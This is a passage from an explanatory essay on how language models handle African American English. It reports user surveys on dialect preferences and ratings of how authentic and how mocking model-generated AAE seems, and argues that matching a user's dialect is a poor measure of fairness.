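*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans, who tended to prefer standard English for formal uses and were more open to AAE in casual ones. Many wanted to choose for themselves. They preferred standard English when a program completes their emails, but found automatic adjustment to their dialect more acceptable in text messages. So even a program that continues the user's own writing should not always match the user's dialect.

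Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans rate text produced by people or by one of three language models. On average, they rated the models' AAE at least as authentic as transcripts of interviews. The models may sometimes have exaggerated the dialect, since annotators found more AAE features in some of the model text than in the transcripts. The annotators also found Llama's continuations of tweets more mocking than the human originals.

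This objection applies to how a chatbot replies, not to how it judges people. Someone who wants answers in standard English still has reason to want a fair rating for a job application written in AAE. But dialect output is a poor measure of fairness, because a model that always answered AAE with AAE would score perfectly for matching the user's dialect while annoying many of its users. In the survey of German dialect speakers, too, more people wanted a chatbot that understands dialect than one that answers in it. Steering could suit users who want a choice, since a developer can turn it on or off without retraining the model, but the audit did not test it as a user-controlled setting.
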